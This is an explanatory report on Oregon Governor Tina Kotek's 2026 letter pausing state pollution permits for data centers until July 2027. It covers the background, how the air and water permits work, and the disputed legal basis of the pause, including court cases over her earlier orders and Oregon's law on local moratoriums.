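# Oregon Governor Kotek's 2026 pause on data center permits: its legal basis, the court challenge and the Legislature's response

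## What did Governor Kotek order in October 2026, and what led to it?

On October 9, 2026, Oregon Governor Tina Kotek sent a letter telling the head of the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centers until July 2027. Most large data centers need these permits before they can be built. The pause therefore holds up most data center development in the state, on private as well as public land, according to Oregon Public Broadcasting's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026).

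Kotek seems to have ordered the pause only through a letter. The Legislature had passed no moratorium, meaning a temporary legal ban on approving or building a class of projects, and Kotek did not go through the public procedure that Oregon agencies normally follow to adopt a rule. The pause also does not seem to be a numbered executive order. Reporters have called it an order and a directive, but the only document they describe is the letter. The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026), reprinted from the Oregon Capital Chronicle, notes that Kotek did issue an executive order four days later, on health care costs.

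New York took a different approach when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62 on July 14, 2026. The order directed the state's environmental department to withhold certain discretionary approvals for data centers that use, or could use, 50 megawatts or more. It was the first statewide pause of its kind in the country, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026).

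Kotek addressed her letter to Leah Feldon, director of the Oregon Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ), which issues the state's air and water pollution permits. She did not address it to the Environmental Quality Commission, the appointed board that adopts DEQ's rules and sets its policy.

### The industry and the Advisory Committee

Oregon had 121 data centers at the start of 2026, with Google, Amazon and Meta among the owners, as Samayoa (2026) reported in *Oregon Gov. Kotek to create statewide data center advisory committee*. Most are near Hillsboro, outside Portland, or around Boardman and Hermiston in eastern Oregon. Amazon alone runs more than a dozen "hyperscale" centers, the largest kind, in the eastern counties of Morrow and Umatilla. Companies have been coming to Oregon for more than 20 years because it has a moderate climate, fairly cheap electricity, no sales tax and generous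 property tax breaks. Banks, online shops and cloud storage firms have relied on data centers for decades, as Wirkkala, Walker and Ferreira (2026) point out in *Understanding Oregon’s Data Center Industry*, a study for the Lemelson Foundation, and AI has more recently added fast-growing demand.

How much Oregon benefits from data centers is disputed, and the estimates of both jobs and tax breaks are uncertain. *Amazon Says Thousands of Oregon Jobs Are on the Line* (McNamara, 2026) gives preliminary modeled estimates that existing centers support about 10,400 Oregon jobs. Only 2,630 of those are direct; the rest are estimated from spending by suppliers and households. Data centers can matter much more locally than the state total suggests, and they account for about 15% of employment in Morrow County. News From The States reported that when lawmakers at a legislative hearing asked about a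 newspaper's figure of at least $450 million in property tax breaks for data centers in 2026, they were told it was "pretty close."

The Legislature had already addressed electricity rates in 2025, when it passed the POWER Act, which put data centers and other very large users in their own rate class. Large industrial customers of Portland General Electric, a major Oregon utility, had been paying about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour while households paid close to 20, Samayoa reported, citing a consumer advocacy group. Kotek's office credits the act with raising rates 29% for data center companies served by the utility and lowering them for its other customers.

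Kotek announced the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee on January 20, 2026, to recommend state policy on water, land, energy, jobs and tax incentives. Its seven members work in energy policy, universities, business and local government. Margaret Hoffman of the Northwest Power and Conservation Council and Michael Jung, an energy and climate policy specialist, are co-chairs. Another member, Dan Dorran, chairs the commission of Umatilla County, which challenged the permit pause in court in November.

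The committee began with a brief that was fairly friendly to data centers. Its charge, the State of Oregon's *Oregon Statewide Data Center Advisory Committee* (2026), set the goal of helping Oregon "take strategic advantage of the economic development opportunity" that data centers bring, while keeping utility costs and environmental effects in check. Kotek's staff repeated that phrase in press releases on July 30 and August 7. By September 8 the phrase was gone, and the committee's job had become to "address growth in data centers." This small change in wording reflects how far the governor's position moved over the summer.

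The committee held seven public meetings between February and August. DEQ staff briefed it on both kinds of permit that Kotek later froze. Kucinski, a deputy administrator for water quality, presented on wastewater in March (Kucinski, 2026), and the department presented on air quality permits on July 31 (Oregon DEQ, *Data Center Air Quality Permitting*, 2026).

The committee had been due to produce a cost-benefit analysis by mid-September and a final report by October. On September 10 it instead released a 20-page document of "preliminary learnings and questions," which held more considerations than conclusions, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *Key Oregon Data Center Report Raises More Questions than Answers* (2026). Kotek had changed the committee's assignment shortly before. The public had 45 days to comment, until October 24, so when Kotek wrote to DEQ, two weeks remained in the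 comment period and the committee had recommended nothing. Its final report reached her on December 2, according to the State of Oregon's committee page, *Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee*. The members urged the state to halve the tax breaks and end secrecy over the resources that data centers use, as McNamara (2026) reported in *State Advisers Urge Oregon to Cut Data Center Tax Breaks in Half*.

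### From a land sale in Salem to a pause on all state land

Kotek first intervened over a single site. In late July, residents of Salem, the state capital, learned that California developers planned a $5 billion data center there, and voiced their anger at a city council meeting. Part of the site was state property under contract for sale, about 32 acres at the Mill Creek Corporate Center. On July 30, Kotek directed the Department of Administrative Services to terminate the contract. In the Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Directs State to Withdraw Land*, she described this as a duty to see that state actions "serve the public interest," and added that she still welcomed new investment, including in technology. Dake (2026) noted in *Oregon Gov. Kotek stops state from selling land for Salem data center* that it was unclear whether losing the parcel would stop the project.

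Eight days later, on August 7, she came out in support of local moratoriums lasting until the committee had reported and the Legislature could consider a new legal framework in 2027. The Oregon Governor's Office announced her position in *Governor Kotek Supports Moratoriums on Data Center Development*. Cities and counties would have to impose the moratoriums themselves, and Kotek's staff wrote that the state had no authority to impose its own.

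The state-land pause followed on September 8, when Kotek ordered every state agency to stop work on any request it had not yet approved for an easement, right-of-way, lease, rental, land-use permit, sale or transfer of state property for a data center. In a letter that day, quoted in Willamette Week's *Kotek Pauses All Consideration of State Land for Data Centers* (2026), her chief of staff, Emerald Bogue, told agency heads to stop immediately, send a status report by September 14 and report any uncertainty about whether work involved data centers. The pause runs through July 1, 2027, unless the governor's office or the Legislature acts sooner, according to the Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*.

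Kotek announced the land order at a rally outside the Capitol against data centers, where she also called on the Legislature to pass a statewide moratorium in 2027. She presented the order as the limit of her powers. "This is what I can do right now under Oregon law," she told the crowd, according to KLCC's *Gov. Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* (2026).

It probably had little effect. *Kotek’s push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (Sierra, 2026) reports that local officials in the east of the state, where the biggest projects are, expected no slowdown. In October, Kotek's office told the Capital Chronicle that no state agency was considering a data center on state land. Agencies may have had nothing pending in September, or they may have dropped what they had. Either way, a developer on private land who didn't need to lease or buy anything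 from the state could continue, but would still need DEQ's permits.

### The letter of October 9

On October 6, DEQ sent Governor Kotek an update on its process for air pollution permits. Her letter of October 9 was a reply to that update, but it also covered water and went well beyond matters of process.

Its first instruction concerns data centers' own permits, of which McNamara lists four types. Two are for wastewater, one for discharges to rivers and streams and the other for discharges to land or groundwater. The other two are for air pollution. A large data center needs the state's Air Contaminant Discharge Permit mainly for its backup diesel generators, while the Title V permit is a federal requirement for bigger sources of pollution. Kotek paused permits relevant to "construction and/or operation," so a company could not build first and get its operating permits later.

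The pause covers expansions as well as new sites, and in Oregon stopping expansions may matter as much as stopping new sites. The Advisory Committee's September document describes data center campuses growing in phases over several years. A pause on new sites alone would have let existing campuses keep adding buildings. Under Kotek's letter, a company partway through building a campus can run what it has but cannot get a new permit for the next phase.

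Kotek also told DEQ to stop processing applications from cities and counties that want to renew or modify their own wastewater permits to accommodate data centers. The likely purpose is to keep data centers from avoiding the first instruction, since one that sends its used cooling water to a city's treatment system may be relying on the city's permit instead of its own. But the second instruction can also delay permits for towns with no data center application of their own. A city seeking a renewal may only want to keep doing what it already does, not expand. How many applications are stopped depends on how broadly DEQ interprets "accommodate."

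The pause ends on July 1, 2027, the same day as the state-land pause. Kotek said she wanted time to "evaluate and digest recommendations forthcoming from the Advisory Committee" and to leave room for reforms that the Legislature might take up in its 2027 session "with my support." The end date fits the legislative session well, since the session opens in January, but it fits the committee review less well, since the committee delivered its report in early December, almost seven months before the pause ends.

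Both of Kotek's reasons concerned time to make policy. She argued to Feldon that the state should not keep approving projects while it was still deciding what its rules should be. Although she had often spoken about the strain on water and energy, neither reason was a finding that a particular data center would pollute the air or water, or that an application failed to meet DEQ's standards.

OPB, The Corvallis Advocate and McNamara do not report a definition of "data center," a size threshold, or any statute or other legal authority that Kotek cited. Hochul's 50-megawatt threshold exempts smaller projects in New York. Without a threshold in Oregon, the permit requirements determine which projects the pause affects. It applies to a mid-sized facility with enough diesel generators to need an air permit just as it does to an Amazon campus, but not to a server room that needs no pollution permit.

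Kotek had issued a press release for each of her earlier steps, but she did not announce this one. It became public on Tuesday, October 13, when Oregon Rural Action, a La Grande nonprofit that had been calling for a three-year statewide moratorium, shared the letter by email. OPB then obtained the exchange between Kotek and Feldon from the governor's office. That evening Kotek was due to face her Republican opponent, Christine Drazan, who had been attacking her over data center tax breaks, in the last debate of the governor's race. OPB's *Oregon counties, cities say data center moratorium could cost them millions* (2026) reported that rural officials said the pause had blindsided them. OPB's *Eastern Oregon governments petition court to lift Kotek’s data center pause* (2026) reported that by mid-November local governments in eastern Oregon were asking a judge to lift it.

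DEQ was still reviewing Amazon's application for an air permit for a proposed hyperscale center in Boardman when Kotek wrote. Residents had sent dozens of comments asking for an in-person hearing, and 700 people had signed a petition for one. Oregon Rural Action said that Feldon would decide on the permit and that the pause could affect it. Kaleb Lay, the group's director of policy and research, expected data center development to stop until the Legislature had a chance to act, "assuming it is implemented the way we think it will be."

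## Which permits are frozen, and why does that stop a data center?

The air permit matters most because every large data center in Oregon needs one. A site may also need a water permit, depending on where its used cooling water goes.

### Diesel generators and the air permit

Data centers need an air permit because of their diesel generators, which provide backup power during outages. When the grid fails, batteries supply power for only about 10 minutes, as Ehrlich (2026) reported in *Why data centers pose an outsized threat to Eastern Oregon’s air quality*. Operators then start dozens or hundreds of generators, each about the size of a train car. Hospitals keep diesel generators too, but on a much smaller scale. Those at OHSU, Oregon's public academic hospital system, can produce 18 megawatts, while those at Amazon's 14 data centers around Boardman, Hermiston and Umatilla are rated for about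 3,700 megawatts.

By July 2026, 39 data center campuses in Oregon had air permits, with a total of 2,482 large generators, or about 64 per campus, according to Oregon DEQ. Some campuses have far more. Amazon's PDX109 site has a permit for 112, according to the company's *Response to Request for Info. (PDX109)*.

These generators rarely run. Operators typically test each one for half an hour every two weeks and run a longer load test once a year. Amazon puts its own total at about 12 hours a year, though Jim Doherty, a former Morrow County commissioner, told Sierra he worried the real figure was much higher. Oregon data centers may run a generator for at most 100 hours a year outside emergencies, and most permits set a lower limit.

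The permits also keep data centers out of a stricter federal category. A site generally counts as a "major source" if it could emit 100 tons a year of a common pollutant such as nitrogen oxides. Because the threshold applies to potential emissions, a large bank of generators can qualify even if it rarely runs. Ehrlich (2026), in *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators*, estimated that Amazon's 14 sites would release about 9 tons of nitrogen oxides an hour during a region-wide blackout. At that rate, an average site would reach 100 tons in about six and a half days.

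Companies stay below the major-source threshold by accepting limits on running hours or fuel, typically around 700,000 gallons of diesel a year for each campus. Regulators call such a site a "synthetic minor" source. Every permitted data center in Oregon is below the threshold, so Kotek's freeze on Title V permits, the federal permits for major sources, probably has little effect for now. Companies are waiting instead for the state's Air Contaminant Discharge Permit.

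That permit controls testing much more than it controls pollution in a blackout. DEQ doesn't regulate emergency generator use at sites below the major-source level, although their total emissions must still stay under 100 tons. Ali Mirzakhalili, DEQ's air quality administrator, told Ehrlich that Amazon would probably exceed its fuel limits in a long blackout, and that "we're not going to stop that." The pause keeps companies from adding more generators but doesn't reduce this risk from the ones already in place.

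The pause also seems to stop projects with cleaner generators. Reports of Kotek's letter mention no exemption for them. Filters and other controls can cut a generator's emissions by about 90%, and Amazon says all its new data centers will have these controls. DEQ has offered a faster permit for well-controlled generators since 2025, but had issued none by July 2026.

Oregon law requires the air permit before the pollution source can be built or operated. The permit DEQ sought comments on for Amazon's PDX194 data center near Hermiston was meant to allow both, according to the Hermiston Herald's *DEQ requests comments on air quality permit for Hermiston data center* (2024).

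### Where the cooling water goes

Many data centers cool their equipment with water. As some of it evaporates, the impurities in the rest become more concentrated. The operator eventually has to dispose of the remaining water, along with any chemicals added to it.

*Water Quality Permitting for Data Centers* (Kucinski, 2026) lists four permits for companies that discharge the water themselves. A general permit sets standard conditions for many similar facilities, while DEQ writes an individual permit for a single site.

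| Where the water goes | General permit | Individual permit |
|---|---|---|
| Land (WPCF permit) | Up to 25,000 gallons a day | More than 25,000 gallons a day |
| River or other surface water (NPDES permit) | Up to 500,000 gallons a day | More than 500,000 gallons a day |

Reports of Kotek's letter don't mention an exception for general permits, so a company probably can't escape the pause just by discharging less.

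Discharge to land is a sensitive subject around Boardman, where the groundwater has long contained too much nitrate. Amazon agreed to pay $20.5 million to settle a lawsuit claiming its data centers at the Port of Morrow had added to the pollution, as Beaver (2026) reported in *Amazon plans another data center southwest of Tri-Cities*.

A company can also send its water to a city's treatment plant. Portland, Hillsboro, The Dalles, Hermiston, Boardman and Umatilla all have data centers on their sewer systems. The city gives permission for this after considering the water's volume and temperature and whether it would need extra treatment.

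The pause on water permits may not matter if the plant can take the extra water under the city's existing permit. But if the city has to change its permit first, Kotek's instruction stops the application.

Cities that only want to renew a permit are in a better position, because an old permit can stay in force after it expires. Just over half of Oregon's NPDES permits have expired but remain in force, according to Oregon DEQ. A town affected by the pause could probably keep treating its sewage under the old terms, but it might have to wait to take on a new data center.

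### From application to decision

To apply for an air permit, a company tells DEQ what equipment it wants to install and how much pollution it expects. DEQ's staff check the plans against state and federal limits. Since 2018, new facilities have also had to go through Cleaner Air Oregon, a state program that assesses the health risk from toxic emissions. Since 2021, they have had to show that their emissions won't raise pollution in the surrounding air above legal standards.

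If the project passes, DEQ writes a draft permit, publishes it for comment and may hold a hearing. After considering the comments, DEQ issues, changes or refuses the permit.

The technical work can take much longer than the public part. At PDX-4, an existing Amazon data center in Boardman, it took about 18 months. The data center has been running since 2013 and has 98 generators, according to Oregon DEQ. DEQ called it into Cleaner Air Oregon in June 2024 and approved its list of emissions in January 2025. Amazon then proposed a method for modeling the risk and revised it after DEQ asked for changes. DeVita-McBride (2025), the project engineer at DEQ, approved the method in July and gave Amazon 120 days to carry out the assessment. Amazon submitted the assessment in October, and DEQ approved it on December 17, 2025, after another round of edits.

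This took almost 18 months, and Amazon then had to submit a permit application form and a fee, according to Oregon DEQ (2025). A new data center might take more or less time, but it would also need to finish its risk assessment before getting a permit. Waits for the department's air and water permits are often more than 18 months, according to the Office of Rep. April Dobson's *HB 4102* (2026), a summary of a bill to speed up permitting.

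Kotek's pause affects only the later steps, at least as DEQ applies it. Antony Sparrow, a DEQ spokesperson, told OPB in November that staff keep working on draft permits until they reach the public comment stage, then stop. DEQ can still check emissions, ask companies for corrections and draft permits, but it doesn't make a final decision on them.

This makes the pause, which lasts almost nine months, much milder for some companies than for others. A company whose draft was ready in October could lose all of that time, while one that applied in the fall of 2026 may lose none, because it might not have reached the comment stage by July anyway.

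DEQ also won't issue a wave of new permits right after July 1, because drafts that have been waiting for public comment will still have to go through it, and some may need hearings. But DEQ could have many finished drafts ready to publish by then. In that case, much of the pause's effect could be a delay, unless the Legislature changes the rules first.

Sparrow's comments, as OPB reported them, don't cover cities' own wastewater applications, so it is less clear whether staff still prepare drafts for those. Whether DEQ may lawfully hold back any of these decisions depends partly on its deadlines.

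### Amazon's application in Boardman

Amazon's proposed hyperscale center in Boardman was further along than most projects. DEQ had opened public comment on the center's air permit in early September, about a month before Kotek's letter, so the technical review had already produced a draft. DEQ mostly still had to hear from the public and decide.

According to DEQ's description of the pause, work on this application should now have stopped. In the last clear report of its status, on October 14, The Corvallis Advocate said it was still under review. No hearing, permit or refusal seems to have been announced since then. Residents who asked for a hearing are also waiting, though many of them presumably welcome the delay.

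The project may be PDX 154, a campus that Amazon plans just east of the Boardman Airport, but the reports on the air permit don't name it. Morrow County's planning commission approved PDX 154 on March 31, 2026, with conditions on wastewater, stormwater and lighting. Beaver described plans for four buildings totaling 816,000 square feet, two 2-acre wastewater evaporation ponds and an 8-acre stormwater pond. Whether or not it is the same project, Amazon could have the land and the county's approval and still be unable to build without an air permit for its generators.

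### What can still go ahead

Data centers that already have their permits can keep running, and a company with a permit for a new building can presumably finish it. The city of Umatilla had four data centers in July and three more in the works, according to Ehrlich. How much the pause slows those three depends on which permits they already had.

Projects that need neither an air permit nor a water permit can also proceed. A small data center might qualify, but a hyperscale one would need another source of backup power, such as large batteries. The California company Copia Power has proposed a 237-megawatt battery site near Irrigon, and Morrow County Commissioner Gus Peterson hopes such projects will let data centers rely less on diesel, according to OPB's *Morrow County data center growth brings both promotion and pushback* (2026). The county was still reviewing the application in November,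 so the site is unlikely to help any data center avoid the pause before July.

Copia has also taken steps toward a data center on federal land near Hermiston. Kotek's state-land pause doesn't cover federal property, but the project would probably still need an air permit from DEQ if it used diesel generators.

Local governments can continue their own approvals during the pause. On November 5, almost four weeks after Kotek's letter, Morrow County officials and Amazon representatives held an event in Boardman to promote data centers. County planners had put up posters explaining how a company gets one approved and zoned. A developer can use the pause to get local permission and be ready when DEQ starts issuing permits again.

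DEQ doesn't seem to have published a list or count of the applications it has stopped. Kaleb Lay of Oregon Rural Action told OPB's *Think Out Loud* (2026) in August that thousands more acres of data centers were on the way in Morrow and Umatilla counties, but planned acreage doesn't show how many applications are pending.

According to Oregon DEQ, the backup capacity it had permitted at data centers rose from 4,485 megawatts in 2023 to 5,881 in 2025, or about 700 megawatts a year. At that pace, a nine-month pause would hold up around 500 megawatts, the equivalent of about 200 generators or three average-sized campuses. The true figure could be quite different, since a few large applications can make up most of a year's total.

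## On what legal basis can the governor direct the environmental agency?

Kotek's office has given only a brief legal explanation for the permit pause. In a statement OPB quoted on October 22, the office wrote that she had directed DEQ to pause the permits "within the agency's administrative authority." In the quoted statement, the office didn't mention a law that gives DEQ this authority, or one that lets the governor decide how DEQ uses it.

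Oregon law gives a governor strong influence over the Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) but puts a separate commission in charge of its policy. No court decision or published Attorney General opinion seems to settle whether a governor can order DEQ to hold back permits. The closest ruling, about union labor on state construction projects, went against Kotek.

### From "lacks authority" to "administrative authority"

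Before the permit pause, the Oregon Governor's Office twice told the public that the state could not impose a moratorium, first on August 7 and then in its September 8 press release.

| When (2026) | What Kotek did | What her office wrote about authority |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Backed local moratoriums | The state "lacks authority to enact a statewide moratorium" |
| September 8 | Paused dealings in state land | The state "currently lacks authority to enact a statewide moratorium" |
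| October | Paused pollution permits | The pause is "within the agency's administrative authority" |

All three statements could be true. A moratorium would forbid something that is otherwise legal, which normally takes a law. Deciding which applications DEQ's staff work on, and when, is part of running an agency. The state could therefore lack the power to ban construction while DEQ has some power over how it handles permits. The pause is narrower than a construction ban, since it spares projects that already have permits.

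Kotek's office hasn't set out this argument in public, as far as the news reports show. It is an inference from the few words the office has used.

The argument is weakest on the pause's effect. For large data centers, withholding every air permit has nearly the same effect as banning construction. OPB's reporters wrote that the pause "amounts to" a statewide moratorium. The Capital Chronicle story in The Corvallis Advocate called it an effective moratorium and pointed out that Kotek had repeatedly insisted she couldn't order one without the Legislature. The City of Umatilla and Umatilla County call it a "categorical suspension" in their petition, according to OPB.

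DEQ is holding back a whole class of applications because of what the applicants want to build, and it will do so until a fixed date regardless of each application's merits. That seems closer to a moratorium than to an ordinary scheduling delay, such as taking longer over one application because staff are busy.

Kotek's office also attributed the authority to DEQ, not to the governor. If that is right, Feldon, as the agency's director, should be the one using it. Yet DEQ spokesperson Antony Sparrow, explaining the pause to OPB, described regulators as following the governor's order. If Feldon decided for herself to hold the permits, the main legal question is whether DEQ may do that. If she was only following an order, it also matters whether Kotek had the power to give it.

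Kotek's office justified the permit pause in October by saying that "Oregonians have made it clear they expect thoughtful, responsible decisions." Kotek had used almost the same words in July when she stopped the sale of state land in Salem (OPB, 2026). That reason suited the land sale better because the state owned the land, and an owner can usually refuse to sell because the public dislikes the buyer's plans. In October the state was acting as a regulator, and public opposition alone isn't normally a reason to withhold a pollution permit. The state-land pause therefore probably has a firmer legal basis than the permit pause, although Kotek's office used a letter for both.

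### The governor's constitutional powers

Article V of the Oregon Constitution vests the state's chief executive power in the governor (Counsel Stack, *Oregon Constitution*). A later section requires the governor to "take care that the Laws be faithfully executed" (Ballotpedia, *Article V, Oregon Constitution*). Neither provision mentions giving orders to agency heads.

Kotek could still argue that her office inherently includes the power to give such orders. The constitution divides the state's powers among three branches, one of which is "the Executive, including the administrative," according to Ballotpedia's *Article III, Oregon Constitution*. DEQ belongs to that branch, and it would be odd for a chief executive to have no say over how executive agencies work.

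But the same article bars officials in one branch from exercising the functions of another unless the constitution expressly allows it, and making law is the Legislature's function. The governor's duty to see that laws are faithfully executed also applies to the laws on pollution permits, which a governor can't rewrite. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether Kotek was managing how DEQ carries out those laws or changing what they require.

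### Who controls DEQ

The Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 468* (2023), the part of state law that sets up the Environmental Quality Commission and DEQ, puts the commission between the governor and DEQ's director.

The governor appoints the commission's five members, subject to Senate confirmation, and can remove them. The law doesn't list any required grounds for removal. The commission appoints the director, who holds office "at the pleasure of the commission," so it can dismiss her without proving misconduct.

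The commission also sets the policies for DEQ's operation. The law makes both the department and its director "subject to policy direction by" the commission, and the sections on their duties don't mention policy direction by the governor. Stopping permits for a whole industry while the state reconsiders its rules looks very much like a policy decision.

These provisions still seem to be in force. *Legislative Review of Executive Appointments*, by the legislative analyst Porter (2026), described the same arrangement in February 2026 under the 2025 edition of the statutes. The Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 998* (2025), sponsored by Republican Senator Daniel Bonham, would have let the governor appoint DEQ's director, with Senate confirmation, and dismiss the director at will. Had it passed, Kotek could have dismissed Feldon herself.

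Governors already choose the heads of some other agencies. According to the State of Oregon's *Agency Head & Board/Commission Appointment Requirements* (2023), the governor appoints the director of the Department of Energy, while the commission appoints Feldon. A letter from Kotek to the energy director would come from the director's boss, but Feldon's formal boss is the commission.

Kotek's letter therefore probably doesn't bind Feldon as a commission decision would. Chapter 468 gives Kotek no direct way to fire Feldon for refusing. Kotek could have asked the commission to act. If it had declined, she could have removed three of its five members and appointed a new majority, since the governor's choice to fill a vacancy takes effect immediately.

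In practice, the letter was hard for Feldon to refuse, because Kotek chooses the commissioners Feldon reports to and can remove them. Kotek also had little reason to expect the commission to resist. Porter's memo lists its members as Matthew Donegan, Ann Gravatt, Karen Moynahan, Silvia Tanner and Mark Webb. All of their terms began, or were due to begin, while Kotek was governor. Gravatt's appointment was then awaiting Senate confirmation.

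Feldon may also agree with the pause, and the law gives her some room to organize DEQ's work. She can make internal rules for "the assignment and performance of its business," as long as they are consistent with other laws. DEQ may also do whatever is "necessary, proper or desirable" to carry out its duties effectively. These powers are plausible sources for the "administrative authority" that Kotek's office mentioned, although the office hasn't cited either one. Both are for getting DEQ's work done, and how far they allow DEQ to stop part of that work depends on what it owes applicants.

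A vote by the commission would have given the pause a stronger legal basis, because the commission has the express power to set DEQ's policy. It can also adopt rules, usually after a public hearing. OPB and The Corvallis Advocate don't report that it voted on the pause. After such a vote, opponents could still have argued that a moratorium exceeded the commission's own powers, but they would have found it harder to argue that the wrong official had made the decision.

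### The ruling on Kotek's union labor order

A judge has already rejected one of Kotek's attempts to direct state agencies. In December 2024 she issued Executive Order 24-31, which required agencies to use project labor agreements on construction projects where onsite labor made up at least 15% of the cost. In these agreements, a project's owner and one or more unions settle pay and working conditions for the whole job.

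A coalition of construction firms sued in February 2025 over Kotek's executive order requiring union labor. The firms argued that the state constitution gives the governor no power to make law, whatever policy she is pursuing, according to OPB's *Contractors sue Oregon Gov. Tina Kotek over executive order requiring union labor* (2025). They said she needed either authority from the Legislature or formal rulemaking by the agencies.

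The state's lawyers answered that Kotek's order was only a policy directive. They called it "a constitutional expression of her role as the chief executive" and denied that she was trying to legislate.

Judge Thomas Hart of Marion County sided with the contractors. He blocked the order in March 2025 while the case continued, and on March 12, 2026, he ruled it unconstitutional because Kotek had overstepped her authority. The order never took effect (VanderHart, 2026, *Oregon Gov. Tina Kotek’s order requiring union work on state projects*). The Oregon Department of Justice said at the time that it was considering its options, and no appeal seems to have been reported since.

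The state may well defend the permit pause in the same way, as a chief executive's instruction to her own branch of government. Hart's ruling shows an Oregon judge can reject that defense. Using a letter this time is unlikely to help Kotek, since a governor who can't do something by executive order presumably can't do it by letter either.

The permit pause looks harder to defend than the labor order in one respect, because it affects private companies and local governments that have asked a regulator for a decision. The labor order concerned the state's own construction projects, where the state, as the customer, might expect some freedom to choose its terms.

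But the pause is more modest than the labor order. It expires in July and adds no requirements for applicants, whereas the contractors complained that the labor order imposed "new legal requirements on state contracting." A judge could decide that a delay of less than nine months is management, even if permanently changing bidding conditions is lawmaking.

Hart's decision also comes from a trial court, so judges elsewhere in Oregon don't have to follow it. The governor can take it as a warning, but it doesn't settle what her powers are.

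### When an agency's policy counts as a rule

In a related case in 2025, the Oregon Supreme Court ruled against the Oregon Department of Transportation, which had negotiated its own union labor agreement for a group of state projects. The department had argued that the agreement was not a rule and so didn't have to go through the state's rulemaking procedure.

The court disagreed. It held that the agreement was a rule because it stated a policy that applied generally to the department's program, and that the department had not adopted it properly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Oregon Update* suggested at the time that the decision could affect the case over Kotek's labor order.

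It could affect the permit pause too. The instruction to hold every data center permit applies to a whole industry, and DEQ has carried it out without a public rulemaking. The state could reply that the pause changes only the order of DEQ's work, not the standards for getting a permit. That reply would be more convincing if DEQ could take as long as it liked to decide an application.

In the transportation case, contractors sued in January 2024, and Judge Jennifer Gardiner stopped the department from using the agreement that April, according to Willamette Week (2025). The Supreme Court ruled a year later. A similar wait would outlast the permit pause, so an early order from a trial judge could matter more than the final ruling.

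### The farm stand pause of 2025

Kotek had paused work at a state agency before, with no reported court challenge. On July 25, 2025, she directed the Department of Land Conservation and Development (DLCD), which oversees land-use planning, to pause its work on new rules for farm stands. She wanted more conversations with farmers and the public, according to *DLCD to postpone issuing proposed draft rules* (Oregon Governor's Office, 2025).

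The department had been considering limits on what farms with stand permits could sell. Souvenirs and other products from outside the farm would have had to relate to its crops. A flower farm, for example, could have sold vases. Weddings and concerts would have needed a permit and a thorough review of their effect on neighbors.

KTVZ's *Governor Kotek pauses farm stand rule changes after public blowback* reports that popular family farms warned the changes might force them to close, while department officials blamed misinformation for much of the backlash. The department announced that it was pausing the changes "at Governor Kotek's direction" and held back the draft it had planned to publish for comment. Republican state Representative Vikki Breese Iverson thanked Kotek for stepping in.

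This is good evidence that Oregon agencies do what Kotek asks, but weak legal support for the permit pause. The department had not formally proposed the farm stand rules, so stopping work left the existing rules in place, and no farmer was waiting for a decision on an application. Agencies usually have a lot of freedom over whether to write a new rule, but less freedom to leave an application filed under existing rules undecided.

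The farm stand episode also didn't test the governor's powers, because the people most likely to sue had gotten what they wanted. But the permit pause clearly hurts some parties, including a city and a county that rely on data centers for revenue.

### Governor Brown's climate order

Kotek's predecessor, Kate Brown, had gone further in using DEQ to do what the Legislature had not. Republican lawmakers had shut down the Legislature two years in a row to stop a cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade emission permits. In 2020 Brown issued Executive Order 20-04, which directed state agencies to reduce emissions.

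DEQ responded with the Climate Protection Program, which began in 2022. The program gradually lowers the limits on emissions from oil and natural gas companies, aiming for a 90% cut by 2050 (Samayoa, 2026, *Oregon’s ambitious greenhouse gas reduction program faces a fresh legal challenge*).

Fossil fuel groups sued early that year, arguing among other things that DEQ had no authority to enforce such a program. In late 2023 the Oregon Court of Appeals threw out the program on the narrower ground that DEQ had not made all the required public disclosures when adopting the rules. DEQ started over instead of appealing, so the courts never decided whether it had the authority.

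The program returned in January 2025, and its legal authority came into question again in April 2026, when nearly 30 petitioners, led by the trade group Oregon Business & Industry, asked the Court of Appeals to decide whether it "oversteps the Environmental Quality Commission's limited authority under Oregon law." DEQ staff have previously said they are confident the agency has the authority it needs.

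This history somewhat favors Kotek. Brown also acted after the Legislature had failed to, and her order led to a large program still running under Kotek. The 2023 decision did not establish that governors lack the authority to direct DEQ.

But the climate program doesn't show that a governor's order can replace formal procedure. Brown's order started a rulemaking that took about two years, and DEQ still lost in court because of a mistake in how it adopted the rules. Kotek's letter took effect without any rulemaking, so the permit pause is more exposed to a procedural challenge than the climate program was.

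The long dispute also shows why DEQ's own authority matters. A governor can tell an agency to use a power it already has, but can't give it a new one by order. Six years after Brown signed her order, the two sides are still arguing about whether DEQ has the authority for the climate program.

### The law on local moratoriums

Oregon has a detailed law on moratoriums, but it covers only local governments. Under Public.Law's *ORS 197.520*, a city, county or special district, such as a water district, must notify the state's land-use department, hold a public hearing and make written findings that justify the moratorium before it can halt construction or land development. The notice must come at least 45 days before the final hearing. In urban areas, a local government can justify a moratorium by showing that it needs to prevent a shortage of public facilities.

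Within 60 days of starting a moratorium, the local government must adopt a program to correct the problem that led to it. Under *ORS § 197.530*, a moratorium based on a shortage of public facilities can last for six months after the program is adopted, before any extension. People with a substantial interest can ask the Land Use Board of Appeals, the state tribunal for land-use disputes, to review the moratorium, according to OregonLaws' *ORS 197.540*.

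The Legislature explained why it wanted these limits in *ORS § 197.510*. It acknowledged that a moratorium may be "both necessary and desirable," particularly when limited in duration and scope, but warned that one can also hurt property owners and interfere with the housing and economic plans of other local governments. Umatilla's officials have a similar complaint about Kotek's pause, which they say threatens investment that their city and county were counting on.

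In late July, before Kotek backed local moratoriums, Hillsboro's council approved a 120-day moratorium on new land-use applications for data centers, the first in Oregon, according to OPB.

The moratorium law covers cities, counties and special districts, but doesn't list state agencies. A 2009 bill in the Oregon Legislature would have added them, requiring them to give notice, make findings and hold a hearing as cities must.

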